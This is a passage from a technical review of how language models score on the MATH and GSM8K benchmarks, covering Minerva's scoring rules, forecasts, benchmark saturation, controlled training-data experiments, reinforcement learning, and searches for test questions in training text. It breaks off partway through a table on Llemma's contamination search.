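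| OCWCourses | 7.1% | +10.5 | +13.2 | 30.8% |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | +2.3 | +19.7 | 78.5% |
| MMLU-STEM | 58.7% | +5.2 | +11.1 | 75.0% |

On MATH, the extra training accounts for about 60% of the improvement. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not report a voting score for PaLM on MATH, so the table doesn't show how much voting would have added without the training.

On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model went from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples, with no further training. The largest Minerva model reached 78.5% with the same number of samples, so the advantage from its extra training is 4.1 points. With one answer per problem the advantage is 2.3 points, not much more than chance could produce on 1,319 problems. The smaller models gained far more from the same text, with the 62-billion-parameter model rising by 19.4 points before any voting. The largest PaLM may already have had most of what school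 word problems require, or the largest Minerva may have had too little further training. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

The voting scores for MMLU-STEM differ from the single-answer scores in both the voting and the use of written working. For the single-answer scores, Lewkowycz and colleagues showed the model five questions with their answers from the same subject and took whichever of the four options it rated most probable, without having it write any working. For the votes, they gave it examples with worked solutions and had it write a chain of thought before choosing. Some of the 11.1-point gain may come from the working, but the paper gives no score for a single written solution, which would separate that effect from the effect of voting.

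Minerva's single-answer scores are the fair comparison with davinci-002, its closest competitor, because davinci-002 also had one attempt per problem. The largest Minerva led by 14.5 points on MATH. On OCWCourses it led by 2.8 points, or about eight of 272 problems, which could be due to chance. The larger OCWCourses gap in the table, 30.8% against 14.8%, compares 64 attempts per problem by Minerva with one by davinci-002.

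Voting could also make up for a model's smaller size. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% on MATH by voting over 256 samples, while a model almost nine times its size scored 33.6% with one answer per problem. The smaller model used roughly 30 times as much computation per problem.

### How much the rules can change a score

Lewkowycz and colleagues scored the 62-billion-parameter Minerva on MATH in several ways. The model and the problems are the same in every row.

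| How the score was counted | MATH score |
|---|---|
| One solution sampled at random | 21.8% |
| The sampled solution the model rated most probable | 23.8% |
| Greedy decoding, answers matched as text | 26.5% |
| Greedy decoding, answers compared with SymPy | 27.6% |
| Majority vote over 256 samples | 43.4% |
| Right answer among the five most common of 256 | 64.9% |
| Right answer anywhere in 256 samples (pass@256) | 84.5% |

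The scores in the first three rows all come from matching answers as text. Choosing the solution that the model rated most probable barely beat a random pick and fell short of greedy decoding. A solution's probability depends on every word in it, so fifty differently worded solutions that reach the right answer may each have a low probability, but a vote counts all fifty towards that answer.

The model's most common answer was right on 43.4% of the problems, and the right answer was among its five most common on 64.9%. A better way of choosing among those five could therefore raise the score by up to 21.5 points. A trained verifier, like the one Cobbe and colleagues built for GSM8K, is meant to pick out the right answer even when it isn't the most common one. Pass@256 is a poor guide to what the model can do, partly because 256 attempts give it many chances to reach the right number by faulty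 reasoning.

The solved examples in the prompt show a base model what a solution looks like and give it the closing sentence that the grading program needs. Without them, a model could solve a problem and still get no credit. Minerva's few-shot MATH scores all use the same four examples, so they don't show how much a different four would have changed the results.

Models trained to follow instructions can answer without examples in the prompt. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the testing code behind many of the company's published scores, gives them a short instruction and the problem. OpenAI describes few-shot prompts as a holdover from testing base models and considers the plain instruction closer to how people use the models. It also tested its models from o1 onwards on MATH-500 instead of the full test set. A MATH score from 2025 therefore comes from a different test procedure than Minerva's,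 though the problems have the same source.

Minerva's rules for comparing answers changed its MATH scores by about a point. Marking can matter much more when answers are long formulas. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, marking errors were the main cause of lost points on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Across all the paper's benchmarks, flaws in the questions or answer keys explained 63% of the apparent mistakes that experts examined.

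### Forecasts for MATH

Minerva scored much higher on MATH than professional forecasters had predicted. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create MATH, commissioned them to predict the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Google announced Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the date of the first forecast. In an invited talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress as much faster than predicted. The 2022 forecast would have been too low even without Minerva, since davinci-002 could solve 19.1% of the problems, although nobody had published its score.

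The forecasters had little evidence to work from. The published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither had used majority voting or a prompt with worked solutions. Minerva used both, was a much larger model, and trained on far more technical text than the exercises used for GPT-2.

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that later predictions came closer. By June 2023 the best score that counted was 69.6%, which Lightman and colleagues had reached with a version of GPT-4. Two weeks after Minerva appeared, Steinhardt had forecast a 41% chance of a result below that. He attributed part of the gain to a larger and better-trained model, and thought another part came from fine-tuning intended only to make the model put each step on its own line. Lightman and colleagues also reached 78.2%, but that result did not count because the model used to judge the answers had been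 trained on MATH test problems.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, generalists with strong forecasting records initially put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% on MATH in 2024. They raised their estimates after taking Minerva into account. AI specialists settled on a median of 80% for 2024, with a 5% chance of more than 95%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) closed at the start of 2025 with an answer of 94.8%, close to the top of the specialists' range.

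These forecasts excluded models that use a calculator or run programs. In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool that writes and runs code, and a reader of Steinhardt's post asked whether that counted. One of the people who collected the human scores for MATH replied that it did not, because the students worked without calculators and the competitions ban them. A program can also try a thousand candidate answers to an AIME problem and keep the one that works, which tests a different skill.

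### Where MATH and GSM8K stand now

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. MATH became saturated about two and a half years after Minerva. In OpenAI's list of scores, GPT-4o scored 76.6% in May 2024. The finished version of o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, scored 96.4%, and in 2025 o3 and o4-mini scored 98.1% and 98.2% at their highest settings. The forecast for June 2025 had been 52%. The list also includes Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which scored 51.9%, slightly more than Minerva did with 540 billion parameters and 64 attempts per problem.

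*MATH 500* (2026), by the independent testing company Vals AI, shows how little the scores now distinguish the leading models. In January 2026 the leaders were Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, xAI's Grok 4 at 96.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 96.0%, each one problem ahead of the next. GPT-5 also scored lower there than the older and smaller o4-mini had in OpenAI's own tests. This is more plausibly due to differences in prompts and marking than to GPT-5 being worse at school competition problems, and at this level such differences can outweigh any difference between the models. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models.

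Other companies have stopped reporting MATH-500 scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores in August 2026 and found none on MATH-500 for the four leading models in their survey. The highest MATH-500 score they found was 98.6%, from Sarvam-105B, built by the Indian company Sarvam AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert-written questions, the same model scored 11.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%, both with tools. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on MATH-500 and still do far worse than another model on harder questions.

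Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, limited its *MATH Level 5* benchmark to the 1,324 hardest problems in the MATH test set, those rated level 5, because models were not yet scoring near the maximum on them. Models have since moved past that level too. By the time of GPT-5, in 2025, publicly available models solved more than 95% of contest problems rated up to 5 on a separate Epoch AI difficulty scale that extends to olympiad problems.

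GSM8K is also saturated, according to *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), an assessment of 158 benchmarks that classes it as a legacy benchmark now useful mainly as a historical baseline. CodeSOTA, a website that compiles scores from many sources, listed leading models at 98% to 99.7% in the spring of 2026. Such lists mix different test procedures, so the order of the models means little. With scores this close to 100%, the disputed answers that Cobbe and colleagues found in GSM8K also matter.

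A score near the maximum can hide errors that models still make. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong or ambiguous answers. On the revised questions, the best models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems, in patterns that wrong answer keys had obscured.

Saturation is now common well beyond mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracked 39 models on 14 benchmarks, including MATH and GSM8K, from 2019 to the end of 2025 and found that the best scores passed 90% at different times on different benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, and asks whether models' solutions are still informative once scores have saturated.

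Its method used only problems that the strongest earlier models had all solved, and only the newer models' correct solutions to them. Another language model compared each of these solutions with one from an earlier model, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how the newer models would do on harder problems. The baseline had only the saturated scores, so it gave every new model the same estimate. Across mathematics, science, coding and cybersecurity, the comparisons cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the baseline's. In mathematics, however, the method failed to beat the baseline in three of the five half-year periods tested, including early 2025, when models trained to reason at length first appeared in large numbers and the judging model underestimated them.

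## Controlled comparisons of training data

Minerva's 50.3% on MATH reflects PaLM's size, the technical text, the solved examples in the prompt and a vote among 64 sampled answers per problem. To find out what the text contributed, researchers train two copies of one model on different text and give both the same test. If nothing else differs, any gap in scores larger than chance would produce must come from the text.

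Both copies of the model had the same original pretraining data, so any MATH problems in it can't explain much of a gap that opens later, but test questions copied into the added text could. A controlled comparison can therefore show that some text raises scores, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the model learned methods or answers from that text.

Training several versions of a very large model is expensive, so most of these experiments use models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

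### PaLM before and after

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested PaLM at three sizes, before and after extra training on technical text. On MATH, the technical text mattered more than size. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised PaLM's score from 1.5% to 8.8%, while training the smallest model on technical text raised its score to 14.1%. On GSM8K, size mattered more. The same increase in size raised PaLM's score from 4.1% to 56.5%, while technical text raised the smallest model's score only to 16.2%. This is probably because school word problems use everyday English, which is common in general web text. Competition problems depend on notation and standard methods, and the usual cleaning of web pages often deletes the formulas.

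Minerva's gains over PaLM could come from longer training as well as from different text, and the Minerva paper reports no PaLM that trained equally long on more general text. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports this control for a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters. After the model trained on another 400 billion tokens of general text, its MATH score went from 3.0% to 3.2%, and its GSM8K score stayed at 2.9%. A copy of the same starting model that trained instead on 150 billion tokens of mathematical web pages reached 13.1% on MATH and 20.5% on GSM8K. Longer training alone is therefore unlikely to explain Minerva's gains.

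### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

In a side experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether a model needs only some practice on the right kind of problem. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM and Minerva on the MATH training problems and their official solutions for 3,000 steps. This covered at most 0.8 billion tokens, compared with the 164 billion tokens of technical text that this Minerva model had already been trained on. They tried it with no solved examples before each problem, with the usual four, and with four random ones.

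Fine-tuning raised PaLM's accuracy to 5.6% at best, far below the 14.1% that Minerva reached without fine-tuning. Lewkowycz and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that was most accurate on the test problems. This can only overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, yet Minerva still did not improve.

PaLM's accuracy kept rising even as it got worse at predicting the official solutions to the test problems. Getting the right answer and reproducing the official wording are evidently different abilities, which matters for any test of memorisation that relies on wording.

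Worked solutions may still help after training on technical text, despite the result for Minerva. In *LLEMMA*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) took Llemma, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on MetaMathQA, an enlarged set of problems built from the MATH and GSM8K training sets. They compared its results with those of Llama 2, a general model from Meta of the same size, after the same fine-tuning.

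| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.2% | 19.4% | 11.8% | 66.4% |
| Llemma | 18.0% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 66.5% |

Llemma improved on both tests, so Minerva's lack of improvement is probably due more to the small number of MATH solutions than to any limit on what fine-tuning can add. Llemma kept a lead of almost six points on MATH after fine-tuning, but its 25-point lead on GSM8K vanished, so a large set of practice problems provided all the benefit there that the mathematical text had.

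### Training from nothing: OpenWebMath

When researchers add technical text to an existing model, the result depends partly on that model's earlier training. Paster and colleagues avoided this by starting from random parameters. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 14.7 billion tokens each. One trained on the Pile, a general collection, one on OpenWebMath, one on ProofPile (papers, textbooks, forum posts and the MATH dataset itself), and one on an equal mix of OpenWebMath and ProofPile. They compared these models with Pythia, an existing model of the same design that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile.

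Models this small fail almost every MATH problem, so the main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives accuracy on the easiest algebra problems in MATH.

| Training text | Tokens | Perplexity, GSM8K | Perplexity, MATH algebra | Easy algebra solved |
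|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 14.7 billion | 2.20 | 1.98 | 2.8% |
| ProofPile | 14.7 billion | 2.24 | 1.72 | 2.8% |
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 billion | 1.91 | 1.65 | 5.6% |
| OpenWebMath and ProofPile | 14.7 billion | 1.90 | 1.62 | 5.1% |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 300 billion | 1.94 | 1.76 | 3.9% |

The OpenWebMath model predicted the text of both benchmarks better than Pythia, which had trained on 20 times as much general text. Its accuracy is weaker evidence of an advantage, because the percentages correspond to only 10 of 178 problems solved, compared with 7 for Pythia and 5 for the Pile model. On a separate set of arithmetic questions that the models answered with code, Pythia scored 21.8% and the OpenWebMath model 16.7%.

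Training on ProofPile improved predictions of MATH but made those of GSM8K slightly worse. ProofPile contains MATH problems, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that benchmark and its style.

Meta trained Galactica, a large model released in 2022, on scientific text from the start. It has no earlier version to use as a baseline, so its scores can't isolate the effect of that text as the scores of these four small models can.

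### Llemma, an open version of Minerva

Azerbayev and colleagues, from several universities and the non-profit EleutherAI, followed Minerva's approach but, unlike Google, published everything. They built their Llemma models by continuing the pretraining of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of computer code. Their dataset, Proof-Pile-2, has 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers, 15 billion from OpenWebMath and 11 billion of mathematical code, including proofs written for proof-checking programs. As in Minerva's mix, 5% of the training used more general text and code. The 7-billion-parameter Llemma trained on 200 billion tokens and the 34-billion-parameter one on 50 billion.

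The table sets these models beside the two smaller Minervas. All the scores use one answer per problem.

| Model | Further training | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 8 billion | 164 billion tokens | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Llemma, 7 billion | 200 billion tokens | 4.5% | 18.0% | 10.5% | 36.4% |
| Llemma, 34 billion | 50 billion tokens | 12.2% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 51.5% |
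| Minerva, 62 billion | 109 billion tokens | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |

The small Llemma gained 13.5 points on MATH and the small Minerva gained 12.6, although they started from different models and were trained on separately collected text. Together, these results are better evidence than either alone that mathematical text raises MATH scores, and they mean that the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to Google's data. The larger Llemma gained about as much as the smaller one from a quarter as many tokens.

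Training on code alone had little effect. Training Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens of code raised its MATH score from 3.2% to 4.5% but lowered its GSM8K score from 11.8% to 10.5%.

Llemma's lead over Minerva at a similar size is harder to interpret, because the two projects started with different models and each wrote its own testing code. When Shao and colleagues later tested both Llemma models, they got almost the same MATH scores as Azerbayev and colleagues, but on MMLU-STEM the smaller model scored 43.1% instead of 37.7%. Differences in testing can therefore explain all of a gap of a few points between models tested by different groups, but not a before-and-after gap measured by one group. Because Llemma's training data are public, anyone can search them for test questions, as Azerbayev and colleagues did.

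### DeepSeekMath and the choice of web pages

Shao and colleagues worked with far more text. Their DeepSeekMath Corpus has 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, almost seven times as many as Minerva's web half. They collected it from Common Crawl in repeated rounds:

1. They trained a small classifier to tell 500,000 OpenWebMath pages from 500,000 random web pages.
2. They ran the classifier over 40 billion pages and kept the highest-scoring ones.
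3. They looked for sites on which more than 10% of the pages had qualified, such as the forum MathOverflow, and marked by hand which sections of those sites were mathematical.
4. They added the missed pages from those sections to the classifier's examples and started again.

The researchers stopped collecting pages after the fourth round because the third had already found almost 98% of the pages in the fourth. They also removed any passage that shared ten consecutive tokens with a benchmark, so exact copies of test questions are unlikely to explain the gains.

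To compare their collection with others, they trained a separate copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model on each for 150 billion tokens. They repeated the smaller collections many times to reach that total.

| Training text | Size | Average passes | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| MathPile (over 85% arXiv papers) | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 15.7% |
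| RedPajama's arXiv papers | 28.0 billion | 5 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 29.6% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 billion | 1 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 33.1% |

The model trained on the new DeepSeekMath collection did best, partly because it was still training on new text while the others were repeating theirs and had stopped improving. The collection's size is not the only reason, because the DeepSeekMath model was already ahead after 50 billion tokens, when the Proof-Pile-2 model had completed about one pass through its data.

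The full-sized model, DeepSeekMath-Base, has 7 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 56% came from the new collection, 24% was code, 10% was arXiv papers and 10% was general text. With one answer per problem, it scored 36.2% on MATH and 64.2% on GSM8K. The 540-billion-parameter Minerva had scored 33.6% and 58.8% in 2022. Minerva scored higher on OCWCourses, by 17.6% to 15.4%, a difference of about six problems, and on MMLU-STEM, by 63.9% to 56.5%.

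DeepSeekMath roughly matched the largest Minerva, a model 77 times its size. Its further training also took about a quarter of the computation, estimated as parameters times tokens and excluding the pretraining of both starting models. The comparison is not controlled, since the starting models, the text and the amount of training all differ. The result still bears on the 2021 forecast that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH, because DeepSeekMath came within four points of that score after further training on 20 times as many tokens as Minerva. Minerva still leads on the two benchmarks that require the most scientific knowledge, and larger models generally retain more facts.

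### Code before mathematics

Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-Base from a programming model, DeepSeek-Coder. They chose this starting point after an experiment on the order of training, again with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Some copies were first trained on 400 billion tokens of general text or code, and some of these were then trained on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text. Other copies were trained in a single stage. In the last two columns, the model wrote a Python program for each problem and submitted the program's result.

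| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Code | 5.9% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics | 20.5% | 13.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

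Shao and colleagues concluded that training on code improves mathematical reasoning whether or not a model uses a program to do the calculation. The evidence is thin for solutions written in words. On these, models trained on code and then mathematical text scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K and 0.9 points higher on MATH than models trained on general text and then mathematical text. Both gaps are under two standard errors if the test sets have their usual 1,319 and 5,000 problems, and each model was trained only once. Nearly all of the improvement on solutions in words came from the mathematical text.

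Training on code clearly helps models solve problems with Python, but the order of training matters in a different way. A model trained on code and then on mathematics lost much of its programming ability. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 25.0% to 12.2%, and its MATH score with Python fell from 10.0% to 9.4%. Mixing the two kinds of text prevented this but made solutions in words somewhat less accurate. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model with 1.3 billion parameters is too small to absorb both at once. If so, that loss of accuracy could shrink or disappear in larger models, which they did not test.

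### Did the papers help Minerva?

Almost half of Minerva's technical training data consisted of arXiv papers, but training on papers did little to improve the scores of DeepSeek's small models. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on MathPile, which is mostly papers, or on the RedPajama papers changed its MATH and GSM8K scores by no more than half a point. Shao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on 40 billion tokens from each collection. Its MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.5% with MathPile and to 11.1% with the RedPajama papers. Its GSM8K score fell from 29.0% to 23.6% with MathPile and to 28.1% with the RedPajama papers. The model also became worse at writing computer-checked proofs.

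The simplest explanation of Minerva's success is that most of the improvement came from the web pages in its training data. Lewkowycz and colleagues never trained a model on the web pages or the papers alone, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out. The explanation is plausible because web pages resemble the benchmarks more than papers do. Most of OpenWebMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages, comes from question-and-answer forums, where people post problems and others solve them, as the benchmarks require. Research papers rarely pose an exercise and work through to a number.

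Training on papers alone may also be an unfair test of their value. The small model trained on RedPajama's papers scored 9.0% on MMLU-STEM, where guessing earns 25%. A model can only score that far below chance by failing to give usable answers. Azerbayev and colleagues saw the same problem in the smaller Code Llama, which often did not finish its working with a valid choice. If training on papers makes a model less likely to give a usable answer, including web pages in the mix could prevent this while the papers add knowledge. Shao and colleagues say they had not tested such a mix or larger models, and ask readers to treat their finding with caution. They still made papers 10% of the training data for DeepSeekMath-Base.

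Two experiments have tested mixtures, but neither settles the question. Paster and colleagues' model trained on equal parts OpenWebMath and ProofPile predicted GSM8K and all seven MATH subjects better than their model trained on OpenWebMath alone, but the ProofPile half contained MATH problems as well as papers. Before training Llemma, Azerbayev and colleagues made short runs with six ratios of papers, web pages and code and measured perplexity on the MATH training problems. The best ratio, 2:4:1, gave 1.478. Doubling the share of papers to 4:4:1 gave 1.487, and the worst ratio, 4:2:2, gave 1.489. Mixtures with more web text and fewer papers did slightly better, but the differences were under 1% and every run included papers. For school and competition problems, the evidence favours web pages over papers in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether the papers helped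 a 540-billion-parameter model with university science.

### What reinforcement learning can build on

Since 2022, companies have added reinforcement learning after pretraining, and it accounts for much of the progress in mathematical scores. DeepSeekMath was an early example. Fine-tuning on 776,000 problems with solutions raised its MATH score from 36.2% to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.7%, slightly above the largest Minerva model's score with majority voting over 64 answers per problem.

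The method that Shao and colleagues introduced for this, GRPO, shows why earlier training matters. The model writes a group of solutions to one question, and each solution *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*. The training program compares each reward with those of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It then makes solutions with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and no solution is reinforced. The model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before this kind of reward can help it solve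 that problem more often.

DeepSeekMath's results fit that account. Reinforcement learning raised the model's majority-voting scores but not its pass@k, so it made correct answers more common on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Later researchers have asked whether this always happens and how much it depends on the model's earlier training data.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used models of 100 million parameters trained only on artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a network of quantities, set its difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and wrote it as a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Because every correct step was known, a solution counted only if the steps and the answer were both right. This removes false positives,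 where a wrong method gives the right answer, which affect scores on MATH.

In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on these problems but did not raise its pass@128. Its pass@128 on longer problems rose when it practiced on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Studies that found no new abilities had tested models on mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while those that found large gains had used unfamiliar puzzles.

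Another experiment varied how much a model saw of a rare story setting in pretraining, before reinforcement learning. The pretraining text included problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the rare one. When the rare setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in it, even though half of the reinforcement learning used that setting. When the share was 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in the rare setting.

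Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, their term for continued pretraining, the stage that turned PaLM into Minerva. They mid-trained the model on worked problems with 11 to 14 operations and divided a fixed amount of computation between this stage and reinforcement learning, counting each token the model wrote during reinforcement learning as about 5/3 of an ordinary training token. On problems of the same length, using 80% of the computation for mid-training and 20% for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt scores. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, scores were better when most of the computation went to reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these longer problems.

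An effect similar to the one in models trained only on artificial arithmetic appears in models trained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues discuss Alibaba's Qwen models, which improve much more under reinforcement learning than Meta's Llama models do. Wang and colleagues' OctoThinker project (2025) continued pretraining Llama models on structured reasoning text, after which the Llama models responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. Researchers disagree about what Qwen learned before reinforcement learning, since even random rewards have raised its scores.

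Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for a formula that links the two stages. Most of their experiments used chess, where a program can check every move and small models can play reasonably well. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and used GRPO on chess puzzles. Their formula predicts the share of puzzles that a model solves in one attempt:

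R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts games it has not seen. Perplexity is another form of the same measure. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ a fixed reference amount of that computation. The first term is the score at the reference amount, and it is higher when the loss is lower. The second term adds g points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation, and g grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens. More pretraining therefore gave a model both a higher score and faster improvement from reinforcement learning.

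When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the total grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very improbable, but it also strengthened wrong ones, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed in the larger models.

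Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with mathematical text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from Nemotron-CC-Math and the rest from a general mixture. They saved 14 versions at points from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, then gave each the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection. Versions with lower pretraining loss again reached higher final scores, and versions with more pretraining improved faster.

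The versions differed mainly in how long they had trained. Each one also finished with 5 billion tokens of the general mixture alone, so the shortest runs had a smaller share of mathematical text. The experiment shows that more pretraining of this kind helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the mathematical text or whether a different ratio would do better. Its model is also far smaller than those companies now train with reinforcement learning. The formula fit well only where models scored neither close to the maximum nor close to zero, and the chess models' rate of improvement depended on size as well as on tokens, so the specific percentages are not reliable estimates for large models. There is stronger evidence that earlier training on technical text makes later reinforcement learning more effective, because this holds for the Llama models in OctoThinker as well as for the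 small models.

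## Searches for test questions in the training data

Some of the gains from training on mathematical text could come from test questions in that text. A direct check is to search the text for them. Google did this for Minerva and found none, while the Llemma team searched an open collection and found hundreds. Most companies keep their training text secret, so researchers also look for signs of memorised questions in what the models write.

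### Two ways to compare texts

Most searches count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. If a test question contains the phrase "the sum of their ages is 53 years" and a web page contains "the sum of their ages is 47 years", the longest run they share is six words. A search for runs of six words therefore reports a match, called a hit, but a search for runs of seven does not.

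BLEU, a score designed for grading machine translations, measures overall similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. It takes the shares of the page's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the question, multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) = 0.71, or 71 out of 100

Both methods rate these phrases as close, although they come from different questions. Both also miss paraphrases. "Their ages add up to 53 years" means the same as the phrase in the test question, but the two share no three-word sequence, so the BLEU score is 0.

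Longer runs make accidental matches rarer. Azerbayev and colleagues found a page on computer graphics that shared ten tokens in a row with an official MATH solution, because both included the matrix for a rotation. Runs of 20 tokens still produced false matches. In one case, a web page and a MATH problem shared wording about the probability that a random number from 1 to 100 has some property. The property was dividing 50 on the web page (answer 3/50) and being a perfect square in the MATH problem (answer 1/10). A developer who only wants to clean training data can accept such errors, since removing a harmless page does little harm. DeepSeek's filter for runs of ten tokens would have removed the graphics page.

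### Minerva's search

To find the MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva was most likely to have memorised, Lewkowycz and colleagues picked the 100 solved problems on which the largest share of its sampled answers agreed. They split the mathematical web pages into 500-character pieces, computed BLEU scores between the pieces and each problem with its answer, and read the 250 highest-scoring pieces. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. The paper's appendix describes the same search with 500-word pieces and 500 pieces read, also without a match.

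The Minerva researchers knew that some MATH problems were on the web, and concluded that these had not made it through their data collection. The search supports a narrower conclusion. It covered 100 problems from a test set of 5,000, about one in twenty of those the model had solved. It left out the arXiv papers and PaLM's original pretraining data, much of which also came from the web. A reworded copy of a problem would have scored too low to be among the passages they read. The model's samples agreed strongly on these 100 problems, which is typical of easy problems, so the model may have been able to solve most of them without having seen them in training.

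In a separate test, Lewkowycz and colleagues compared Minerva's solutions with the official ones. They sampled 256 solutions to each of the 5,000 problems, and for 160 problems at least one correct solution scored 80 or more on BLEU. These solutions tended to be short, and there are few ways to write a short solution. One was identical to the official text, a single line that works out |a/b| as 6/4 = 3/2. Another scored 80 with different working. To simplify 3/√27, the official solution multiplies top and bottom by √3, while Minerva rewrote √27 as 3√3 and cancelled the threes.

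The Minerva researchers then discarded every sample above a given BLEU score and repeated the majority vote with the rest. Accuracy held up even when the cut-off was fairly low, so Minerva's score did not come from reproducing official solutions. The 160 problems are also only 3.2% of the test set, while the model solved 43.4% by majority vote.

This test can't detect the weaker form of memorisation, because a solution learned from another source has a low BLEU score against the official one and is still counted in the vote.

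### Llemma's search of an open collection

Azerbayev and colleagues could search more thoroughly because Llemma's added training text is public. They checked every MATH test problem and solution against the web pages in that text, called OpenWebMath, and against the mathematical code, counting a hit whenever 30 consecutive tokens matched. They found hits for 348 problems, about 7% of the test set, in 717 OpenWebMath documents. Only 34 official solutions had hits. For GSM8K, they found hits for two problems and no solutions, which is expected because contractors wrote the problems for the benchmark.

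They then read 100 randomly chosen hits between a problem and a web page.

| What the page contained | Pages |
|---|---|
| The problem with no solution | 41 |
| A different solution with the same answer | 49 |
| A different solution with a missing or wrong answer | 9 |
| The official solution | 1 |

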